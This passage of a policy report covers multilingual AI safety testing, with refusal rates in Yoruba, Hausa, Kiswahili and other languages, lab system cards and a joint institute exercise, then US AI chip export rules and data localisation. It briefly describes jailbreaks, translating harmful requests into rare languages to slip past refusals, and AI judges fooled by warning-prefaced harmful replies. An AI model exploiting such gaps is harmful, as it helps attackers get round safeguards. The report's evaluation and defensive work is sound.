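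The repair would have given Yoruba speakers mixed results. Before it, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5 percent of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. After it, the model refused 87.2 percent of the harmful requests but also 48.6 percent of the harmless ones. Gemma 2 improved on both counts, refusing 90.4 percent of harmful requests and 25.6 percent of harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B still refused only about a third of harmful Yoruba requests. The repair requires access to the model's internals, so only the lab could apply it to a closed model like Gemini.

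More training in the language helps too, but in a Hausa experiment by Lemofouet and colleagues, no version of the model was safe, helpful and fluent at once. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 machine-translated refusals that people had corrected. The share of its refusals in readable Hausa, meaning of medium or high quality, rose from under four percent to 32 percent, but the model also refused 40.5 percent of harmless questions, up from 9.6 percent. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations raised the readable share to 45 percent and brought false refusals down to 24.5 percent. A further round of training, in which the model learned to prefer the better of two replies, cut false refusals to 11 percent, but about 95 percent of its refusals were in poor Hausa again.

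The quality of training examples can matter more than their number. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that 40,000 carefully filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones in a Hindi study. They also describe a project that copied refusals from a stronger model into weaker ones. Without filtering, some of the weaker models became up to 16.6 points easier to jailbreak. Training a model on harmless text in a new language can also weaken its refusals, which is a risk for anyone adapting an open-weight model to local needs. More encouragingly, Shah and colleagues found that Sarvam-M, which has specialised training for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, though it did very badly in languages outside its training.

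A local developer can also screen requests with a separate classifier instead of changing the model. Most ready-made classifiers do this poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while others tended to block harmless ones. They trained their own classifier on African data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size, which makes it cheap enough for a small company to run. They also built a refusal detector that scored over 90 out of 100 in both English and African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored under 70. Their detector could replace the English phrase list in a test like LSR.

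Outsiders can therefore do a lot to make open-weight models safer. A hospital in Ibadan could put such a classifier in front of a downloaded model and test the combination with its Yoruba-speaking staff. For closed models, outsiders can supply data and evidence. Faruna, for example, has prepared LSR for the public collection of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute maintains. But only Google can change what Gemini refuses in Igala, which is not among AfriGuard's ten languages.

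## Who tests models before release, and in which languages

A lab can fix weak refusals in Yoruba before releasing a model only if someone has tested the model in Yoruba. Labs do most of this testing themselves. Some governments of countries without frontier labs have also run multilingual tests, mostly on models that were already public.

### Languages in the labs' own reports

Anthropic ran safety tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It gave the model harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy and counted the replies that did not help with the harm. It also asked harmless questions on sensitive subjects in the same languages, to measure how often the model refused them unnecessarily.

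Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when testers accessed it as a software developer would, with no added instructions. In Anthropic's own app, which adds safety instructions to every conversation, the rate was 99.53 percent. If a company in Nairobi built a chatbot on Fable without such instructions, it could give about 11 times as many harmful replies to these requests as the app. Anthropic grades strictly, though, and many of the replies it counted as harmful discouraged the user but gave too much detail. In both settings, the model refused less than half a percent of harmless requests.

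Those rates pool all seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of requests, Fable could have scored 97.1 percent in six of them and only 80 percent in Hindi, and the pooled figure would still be 94.7. A regulator in Delhi can't rule this out from the published results, though nothing suggests it happened. Anthropic traces most of the drop from its previous model, Opus 5, to requests about illegal drugs.

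Anthropic tests general ability in many more languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94 percent on a translated knowledge exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and scored 93 percent on another exam in English and ten Indian languages. Anthropic therefore has good evidence that Fable understands Yoruba, but it has published nothing on what Fable refuses in Yoruba, which is concerning given GPT-4o mini's results in that language.

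OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, gives less detail about languages. Its chapters on harmful requests and jailbreaks break the results down by subject and do not name the languages. OpenAI builds its main test from difficult real conversations, so some of the requests are probably not in English, but it is unclear whether any are in Swahili.

In October 2025, OpenAI released a model for developers to use as a safety filter. *Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports its performance across 14 languages on a general-knowledge exam, which is an odd way to test a safety filter. A company in Jakarta can learn from the results that the model can handle exam questions in Indonesian, but not whether it recognises threats in Indonesian.

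Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro has one line on multilingual safety, which gives the change from the previous model and lists no languages. The widest published coverage may come from a Chinese lab, DeepSeek, which reported safety scores in 50 languages in the 2025 version of its paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek has far less money than OpenAI or Google, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason American labs publish shorter lists.

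Roughly 2.4 billion people speak one of Anthropic's seven languages as their mother tongue, and nearly six billion do not. Many of those six billion also speak English, French or Russian, but perhaps half the world's population speaks none of the seven. The biggest omissions are Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Urdu and Indonesian. Spanish and Portuguese are probably the least worrying, since models learn from huge amounts of text in both. The ROK-FORTRESS result is fairly reassuring for Bengali, though it pooled three languages and tested Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model.

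### The ten-language test led by Singapore

A network of AI safety institutes ran the largest multilingual safety test by governments. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run three joint exercises. The second, in 2025, focused on languages, and the third on AI agents.

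*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise. It used 699 prompts from three existing test sets, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated them from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing over 6,000 new prompts (some languages got only part of the set). Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models on the prompts, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The paper gives the size of both as 20 to 30 billion parameters, which doesn't fit Mistral Large, so the Mistral model may have been a smaller one.

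A third AI model judged whether each reply was relevant and avoided enabling harm. People fluent in the language then judged the same replies, and their judgment overrode the model's when the two differed.

One model gave acceptable replies 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Most languages scored slightly below English, none by more than about 10 to 15 points. Results were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain this. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored eight points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

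In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on some kinds of harm. Vij and colleagues call them only Model A and Model B, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them could not tell from the study which did better.

### Where the automated judge failed

Labs and researchers rely on AI judges because reading thousands of replies is slow. In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human readers on more than five percent of replies. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9 percent), Telugu (15 percent) and Mandarin (10.6 percent).

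Most often, the reply opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained how to store the hair and recommended seeing a lawyer. The judge passed the reply as factual, but the human reader rejected it because it helped the user go ahead without the man's consent.

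The models also tended to refuse indirectly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat no can sound rude. A phrase-matching program like Faruna's would miss many of these refusals even if someone translated the phrases.

The AI judge disagreed with the readers less often in Kiswahili, on at most five percent of replies, than in Japanese. A different small group of people read each language, and the Japanese readers may have been stricter, so the result doesn't show that AI judges understand Kiswahili better. If every group had also marked the same few hundred English replies, the institutes could have measured how strict each group was and corrected for the difference.

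Local law also complicated the testing. Canada's team translated the prompts into Cantonese for a Hong Kong audience but judged the replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer made sense as tests of harm.

### What each country contributed

Singapore had the most control over the testing. It ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, wrote the guide for the human readers and led the analysis. Accounts differ on whether it led alone. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and Britain as joint leads.

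Japan supplied 48 of the prompts, from a test set built by its National Institute of Informatics, and repeated the Japanese tests independently on its own computers. Australia did the same for Mandarin. South Korea handled the translation, judging and analysis for Korean.

Kenya's four named contributors did the equivalent work for Kiswahili and wrote that chapter of the report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African testing projects, classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests, and the study finds no record that Kenya had a right to.

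That verdict seems a little harsh, because most of the other participants didn't choose the models either, and Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors. The prompts and Moonshot are public and both models are downloadable, so Kenya can repeat the tests without anyone's permission. It would need computing power and staff time, which Japan and Australia had. The more serious problem is that the harms tested came from American and Japanese test sets. Nobody asked Kenyans to write prompts about problems such as mobile-money fraud or election violence in Kenya.

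Nearly all of the world's roughly 80 million native Telugu speakers live in India, but India was not among the participants, so another country's institute decided what counted as a harmful answer in Telugu. India had more influence as a host. At its AI summit in February 2026, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages. Seven months later, Anthropic's published safety test covered one Indian language, Hindi.

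Singapore has also looked for harms that translated tests miss. In late 2024 its media regulator brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to probe four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The participants drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes. They wrote their own prompts, so they could try insults and assumptions that an American test set would not contain.

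### What Britain's institute sees and changes

Britain's AI Security Institute has gained more influence through testing than any other body outside the United States. It has no legal power over the labs, but they give it early access to their models because its staff find weaknesses that the labs' own testers have missed.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how government testers had examined their safeguards. OpenAI had given the British testers versions of its models with some safeguards removed, along with non-public details of how its filters worked, so they could attack the protections against biological weapons. The testers sent more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and further classifier training. Anthropic let British and American government testers try prototypes of its classifiers. After the testers found a universal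 jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

These changes reached users everywhere, not only in Britain, but this kind of influence is expensive to copy. Britain put £100 million into the institute's predecessor in 2023 and hired researchers who could have worked at the labs. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement on testing with Anthropic in October 2025, but there is no public evidence yet that its findings have changed a model before release.

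Britain's institute can't stop a launch, and the labs decide which of its findings to act on. The White House can also interrupt its access, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. The findings that the labs have credited to the institute concern weapons and hacking, so they are weak evidence of whether a government could get better safety in its own language this way.

### Whether a result in another language has changed a release

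No lab appears to have said publicly that it delayed or altered a release because of a non-English test result. The Singapore-led exercise could not have had that effect, since both of its models were already available to download. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also warned against reading the results as evidence that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

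The labs may well have made such changes quietly. Refusals in low-resource languages have improved a lot in the best closed models since 2023, and it's hard to see how that happened without the labs testing in those languages. Outsiders could check whether a lab had made these changes if it published its safety scores for each language, along with a minimum that each language had to reach before launch. If a score fell below the minimum, the lab would then have to delay the launch or explain why it went ahead.

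### What wider coverage would cost

A crude safety test in several languages costs almost nothing and can run on a single consumer computer in about two hours. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B this way with harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One AI model translated the requests and another judged the replies. Llama gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests and between five and eight in each of the other languages.

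With only 75 requests per language, the differences among the five languages are not meaningful, and zero unsafe replies out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about four percent. But the total across the five, 35 unsafe replies out of 375, is very unlikely to be due to chance. A small version of Llama Guard judged the replies. Azime and colleagues found that this family of classifiers tended to miss harmful requests in African languages, so the true rates may be higher. A lab could use a test like this to decide where to send human readers.

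Human readers cost more, but not much for a frontier lab. If two people each read a model's replies to all 699 prompts from the joint exercise, at two minutes a reply, the work would take about 47 hours per language. Covering all 42 languages in which Anthropic already tests general ability would take roughly 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job for a year. Translation would add to the cost, and the lab would have to repeat the reading for every major model. Even so, cost is a poor reason to skip tests of ordinary harms such as fraud, violence and self-harm.

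Testing whether models help with weapons is much harder to extend to more languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) describes the difficulties on behalf of the leading labs, which fund the forum. Testers need to be both native speakers and experts in, for example, chemistry, and few people are both. The questions can be dangerous if they leak, and each extra translator adds to that risk. Export controls may restrict who can see the questions, which could keep a Kenyan chemist from working on a Kiswahili version. Testers also have to know what someone could already find by searching the web in that language, because a model's answer adds more where little else is available.

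### Testing a sample of languages

Nobody can test all of the world's 7,000 or so languages in depth, and most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers: full testing for a few high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. It would choose languages by number of speakers, language family, script, scarcity of text and the presence of people likely to misuse the model.

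Choosing test languages mainly by number of speakers makes sense for protecting ordinary users, but it works badly against attackers. Someone in London who wants help with a weapon can translate the request into Igala, however few people speak it. The forum therefore recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in other tests.

A fixed list also lets a lab train its model to do well on exactly those languages. It would be better to keep a core of widely spoken languages and add, say, ten drawn at random from the next 200 for each release. The lab would not learn which ten until training was over. Their average score would be a fair but rough estimate for the languages that nobody tested. The average could still hide a very low score in one language, so the lab should publish the lowest score as well. The 31-point gap in Kiswahili is a reason to repeat the draw for every model,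 since a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

Institutes in countries without frontier labs could supply much of what pre-release testing in their languages needs. Kenya's institute could write a secret Kiswahili test based on harms in Kenya, then ask each lab to run it before launch and return the replies for Kenyan staff to judge. The institute would not need access to the model's parameters or a budget anything like that of Britain's institute. The labs would have to agree, and Kenya's main offer in return would be a better test than they could write themselves.

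## How US chip rules decide where AI data centres are built

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips or more, and serving one to millions of people also takes a great many. Evaluating a model can take none, so an institute in Nairobi could judge a model's replies in Kiswahili without owning any. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law also applies to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can need a licence from Washington. The main alternative is Chinese chips, which are weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that even Nvidia's H200, no longer its best chip, outperforms the domestic chips available to Chinese labs.

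### Where the chips are

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) summarises a census of the places where cloud companies rent out AI chips. The census divides countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host enough computing power to develop AI models, those in the "Compute South" can mainly run models trained by others, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful AI compute.

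Researchers at Oxford University found AI data centres in only 32 countries in 2025, and none in more than 150 others. American and Chinese companies ran over 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations could rent. The same year, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent.

Neither count is complete. The census of rented chips misses the clusters that labs build for themselves, and Epoch AI knew of only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. But most of the large private clusters are also in the United States, so the true distribution is probably not much more even.

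### The security reasons

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has given three main reasons for limiting access to chips abroad. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets them out most fully.

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to sell the best AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have used subsidiaries in other countries to buy them instead. They can also rent chips in other countries over the internet. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba.

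BIS also worries about theft of model weights. Someone who copies a frontier model's weights can send them anywhere instantly, and nobody can get them back. BIS considered this a risk even in an allied country with strong export controls.

The remaining reason is that BIS wanted only countries it trusted to have clusters large enough to train the next generation of models. It argued that this would give people time to understand each generation's dangers and build safeguards before weights and clusters of that size spread. By this reasoning, a very large cluster in Brazil could be a problem even if no chip left the country and no Chinese company used it.

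The diversion argument has the strongest evidence of these, but Washington has since weakened it by allowing some sales to China itself. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register permits licensed exports of some chips if shipments to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers receive. Licensed sales have one advantage over smuggling, because the US government knows who the buyer is and can require checks on remote users. Still, a Malaysian operator could fairly ask why it needs a licence meant to keep chips from Chinese companies that can apply to buy some directly.

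### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and ten EU countries | Generally no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain rules |
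| Middle | About 150 countries, including India, Brazil, Poland, Israel, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | A national cap, with higher limits for companies that passed a security review |
| Restricted | Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea | BIS would normally refuse |

The group of restricted countries came from an older list for arms sales, so it also included Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, though neither was suspected of building frontier models.

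BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. The cap for each middle country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could have its cap doubled by giving Washington suitable security assurances. Small orders had a separate allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, enough for most universities and hospitals.

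Approved companies could go well beyond the national cap. A company from the middle group that passed the review could have up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS set this limit at roughly the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need a year earlier. A cloud company from the favoured group could build anywhere outside the restricted countries, but could put no more than 25 percent of its AI compute in the middle group and no more than seven percent in any one middle country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. An American company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 in India, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

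The security conditions built on an October 2024 scheme for approved data centres, which already required the host country to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Under the new rule, applicants had to disclose their dealings with the Chinese government and military. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. Approved companies from the favoured group had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. BIS also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which companies could store abroad only under strict security. It exempted open-weight models and placed no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a bank in Warsaw could still use American chatbots.

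### Objections and withdrawal

Governments in the middle group objected mainly to being placed in it. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, had the same cap as countries with no US alliance. The rule also divided the EU's single market, putting 17 member states in the middle group and ten in the top one. Senior European Commission officials Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

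The caps would have made little difference to most of the 150 countries, because 50,000 H100s was far more than they had or could power. The countries with reason to complain were those with money and large plans, such as the Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Switzerland and Israel. Their local companies had to pass a review and then stay a generation behind the frontier, so the easiest way for such a country to host a very large data centre was to invite an American company to build it.

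In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Formally repealing the Diffusion Rule took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the repeal to 19 November 2026 and describes a long period when companies were unsure which parts still applied. In May, BIS (2026) tried to settle one point by issuing guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

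The Diffusion Rule set a public quota that was the same for every country in the group, so Ghana had the same quota as India without having to negotiate for it. Critics of the rule seldom mentioned this advantage for smaller countries. Under the policy that followed, a country's access to chips depends on what it can negotiate.

### Deals, packages and Pax Silica

The administration's first substitute was bilateral deals, in which a government offers investment and security promises in return for chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both made one in May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf.

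In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. It invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government offers financing and diplomatic support to the packages it selects. A country that accepts one gets American models along with the computers to run them. This may suit a government that has neither, but it ties the choice of model to the purchase of hardware.

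Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain declaration, had 24 signatories by September, according to Brookings. It covers critical minerals, semiconductors, compute and models. Signing it does not entitle a country to chips. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling recipients that signing was a commitment they could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was obviously aimed at a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July with 29 members, including Kazakhstan, which had also signed Pax Silica. Brookings worries that the wording could also apply to a joint project between Japan and Europe, for example. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

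Formal rules returned in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and restores older requirements for several other groups of countries, including one that contains the UAE. In the five named countries, it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that those countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

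The rule also restricts renting. An exporter now needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute (only about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked sites. The limit also covers changes of use after delivery, so an operator who bought chips legally for a local bank needs a licence before renting them to Alibaba.

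BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule has already taken effect, so foreign governments can object only after the fact, as with the order against Fable 5.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE got more from the bilateral approach than any other country without a frontier lab. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as part of a new framework between the two governments. The first stage, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion.

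In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in US data centres for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the companies developed their agreement in close coordination with the US government.

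G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the campus project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Under the plan reported in Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the cluster, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the network.

The evidence on who may use the chips is patchier. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, which reads like promotional material, says the site is dedicated to American companies. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution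 to the most advanced models. Both could be true if Emirati agencies use the cluster as customers of OpenAI and Oracle. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that the deal also included free nationwide access to an enhanced ChatGPT.

The two governments have said little in public about security terms beyond the promise about China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42, on condition that G42 met strict security and reporting requirements. Cisco's network follows a "zero-trust" design, in which every user and device has to prove its identity, even inside the building.

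An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so the campus's first 200 megawatts could power about 140,000 of them, nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country over three years. American operators would have had a separate limit, but a five-gigawatt campus would have been very hard to fit under any of these limits.

Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that the first phase of the campus was complete, with two buildings for 200 megawatts, or four percent of the planned total. The builders had aimed to finish it in the third quarter, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. It is not clear how many chips were running, since finished buildings can stand partly empty while chips arrive. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use well under half of the 200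 megawatts, though the American operators may have brought in more under their own licences.

The rest of the plan is changing because of the threat of Iranian attack, a danger that BIS had not listed. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states during the war that began in February 2026, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces released a video that marked the Stargate site as a possible target. Reuters' sources said the UAE now expects to spread the later stages across the country, with some facilities underground and air defences around them. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Washington had judged the location of a cluster mostly by who might steal from it or rent it, but in the Gulf the risk of bombardment turned out to be at least as urgent.

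### Malaysia's private boom

Malaysia attracted its data centres through the market, without a deal between governments. Investors have committed nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) puts the figure for the first nine months of 2026 at 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) and reports that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese firms.

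Rumours of a licence requirement held up data centre construction in Malaysia before the rule was issued. In mid-November, with new controls expected and a smuggling investigation under way, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres there had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

After the announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. Malaysia also asked Washington to clarify the restrictions, and planned to notify its 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The need to ask suggests that Malaysia had not helped to shape the rule.

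On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament he accepted that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but rejected any similar condition on Chinese or other investors (*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). He had told Trump the same in Manila. His position concerns chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule concerns chips that Malaysian data centres import. His refusal does not loosen that rule, because the US government can deny a licence without Malaysia's agreement.

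The exemption for American companies is likely to change who builds data centres in Johor. Google can bring chips to its planned $15 billion project if the exporter files a report, while a Malaysian operator nearby needs a licence for the same chips. Malaysia could end up with nearly as many data centres as before, but a smaller share of them would be locally owned.

### Control over the models

Neither country has gained a visible say over how frontier models behave. The published terms of the Abu Dhabi deal give the UAE no part in deciding what ChatGPT refuses, which languages OpenAI tests or when it releases a model. The UAE could shut the site down, but it would lose the service and a large investment.

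Hosting the chips would also have done little to protect the UAE from an order like the one in June. Anthropic would have had to cut off Emirati users even if it had been running Fable 5 on a server in Abu Dhabi. Chicago Policy Review recommends giving allies written guarantees against abrupt withdrawal. The UAE was better placed than almost any other country to demand one, but the documents the parties have published contain no such guarantee.

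Investment may give the UAE another way to influence frontier labs. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reports that OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that needs that much money will listen to its investors, at least about business in their own country. Chicago Policy Review is less optimistic about the long run, arguing that the more indispensable a foreign supplier of capital or energy becomes, the harder Washington will try to develop a domestic alternative.

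The chips that G42 controls itself probably matter more for this purpose than the larger number that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate. An Emirati company with its own chips can, within the limits of its licence, train or adapt a model and decide what the model refuses. The UAE already has one such model, K2-Think, which Graylin and Rosenwasser note is built on Alibaba's Qwen. It was released some months after the UAE had promised to cut AI ties with China, which shows that such a promise does little about open-weight models. K2-Think's Emirati developers could change the choices Alibaba had made, which they could not have done with OpenAI's choices in ChatGPT.

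## What a country gains by requiring data and computing at home

Data localisation laws, which require certain data to stay inside a country's borders, are one way to gain authority over foreign technology companies without owning any chips. Any government can pass such a law, though few can expect a five-gigawatt campus like the one planned in Abu Dhabi. How much a country gains depends on whether only the stored data is local, or whether the computers that run the model, the company that operates them and the model itself are local too.

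### Which foreign powers survive

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi keeps its patient records on a server in the city and uses an American chatbot to summarise them. A Kenyan court can have the server seized, and a Kenyan regulator can inspect it. But each time a doctor asks for a summary, the record may go to a data centre in Virginia or Ireland, where other countries' laws apply.

American authorities can also reach the stored records if an American company runs the server. Microsoft once refused to give US prosecutors emails it kept in Ireland, and an appeals court sided with the company. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is, in response to a valid warrant. Chinese law places similar duties on Chinese companies.

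If the model also runs in Kenya, the record no longer has to leave the country, which gives the hospital better privacy. But the CLOUD Act still applies to an American operator, and the US government can still order the lab to withdraw the model, which could stop the hospital's service overnight.

To escape both powers, the hospital would need a Kenyan operator and a model that nobody abroad can withdraw, which in practice means an open-weight one. US export law would still affect the operator's next purchase of chips, and the model would still refuse whatever its developer had trained it to refuse unless someone in Kenya retrained it.

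### Local hosting and the June shutdown

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was a good test of local hosting because at least one data-centre region outside the United States was offering Fable 5 at the time. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, launched the model on 9 June in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Its product announcement, AWS (2026), listed "regional data residency" among the features of Bedrock, the service customers used to reach the model.

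Three days later AWS revoked access "for all users in all regions", according to its status notice, which is copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Users of the Stockholm region therefore lost the model, as did users of the Virginia region. The news site ActuIA also reported that AWS had confirmed the revocation.

The order applied to people by nationality, so it covered a Swede whether the model ran on servers in Stockholm or Virginia. Customers lost access to the model but kept their files, whether those files were stored at home or in the United States.

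Hosting in Stockholm may also have guaranteed less than it seemed to. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* shows that one of Bedrock's two interfaces could route requests only within the United States or worldwide, so a request sent from Sweden could be processed in another country. Customers also had to let Amazon share their requests and answers with Anthropic, and AWS warned that this data would leave its "data and security boundary". A company that chose Bedrock for data residency would have had to give up part of it to use Fable, at least until Anthropic relaxed its storage rule in September.

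Fable returned to Bedrock on 1 July. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese firm Classmethod, reported that it was available that day in five regions, three in the United States and one each in Ireland and Tokyo. Stockholm was no longer among them, so a customer that had picked it to satisfy a regulator would have had to choose another region. A test call through the United States worked, but one through Tokyo failed, apparently because of a data-retention setting.

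### Who operates the world's data centres

The operator's nationality matters a great deal, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to find out how many data centres have foreign operators. It covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States.

They searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024 by asking an AI search tool the same question about each country, and followed up by hand where it found nothing clear. They took the data from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked each entry themselves. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for size because few projects publish their computing capacity.

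| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
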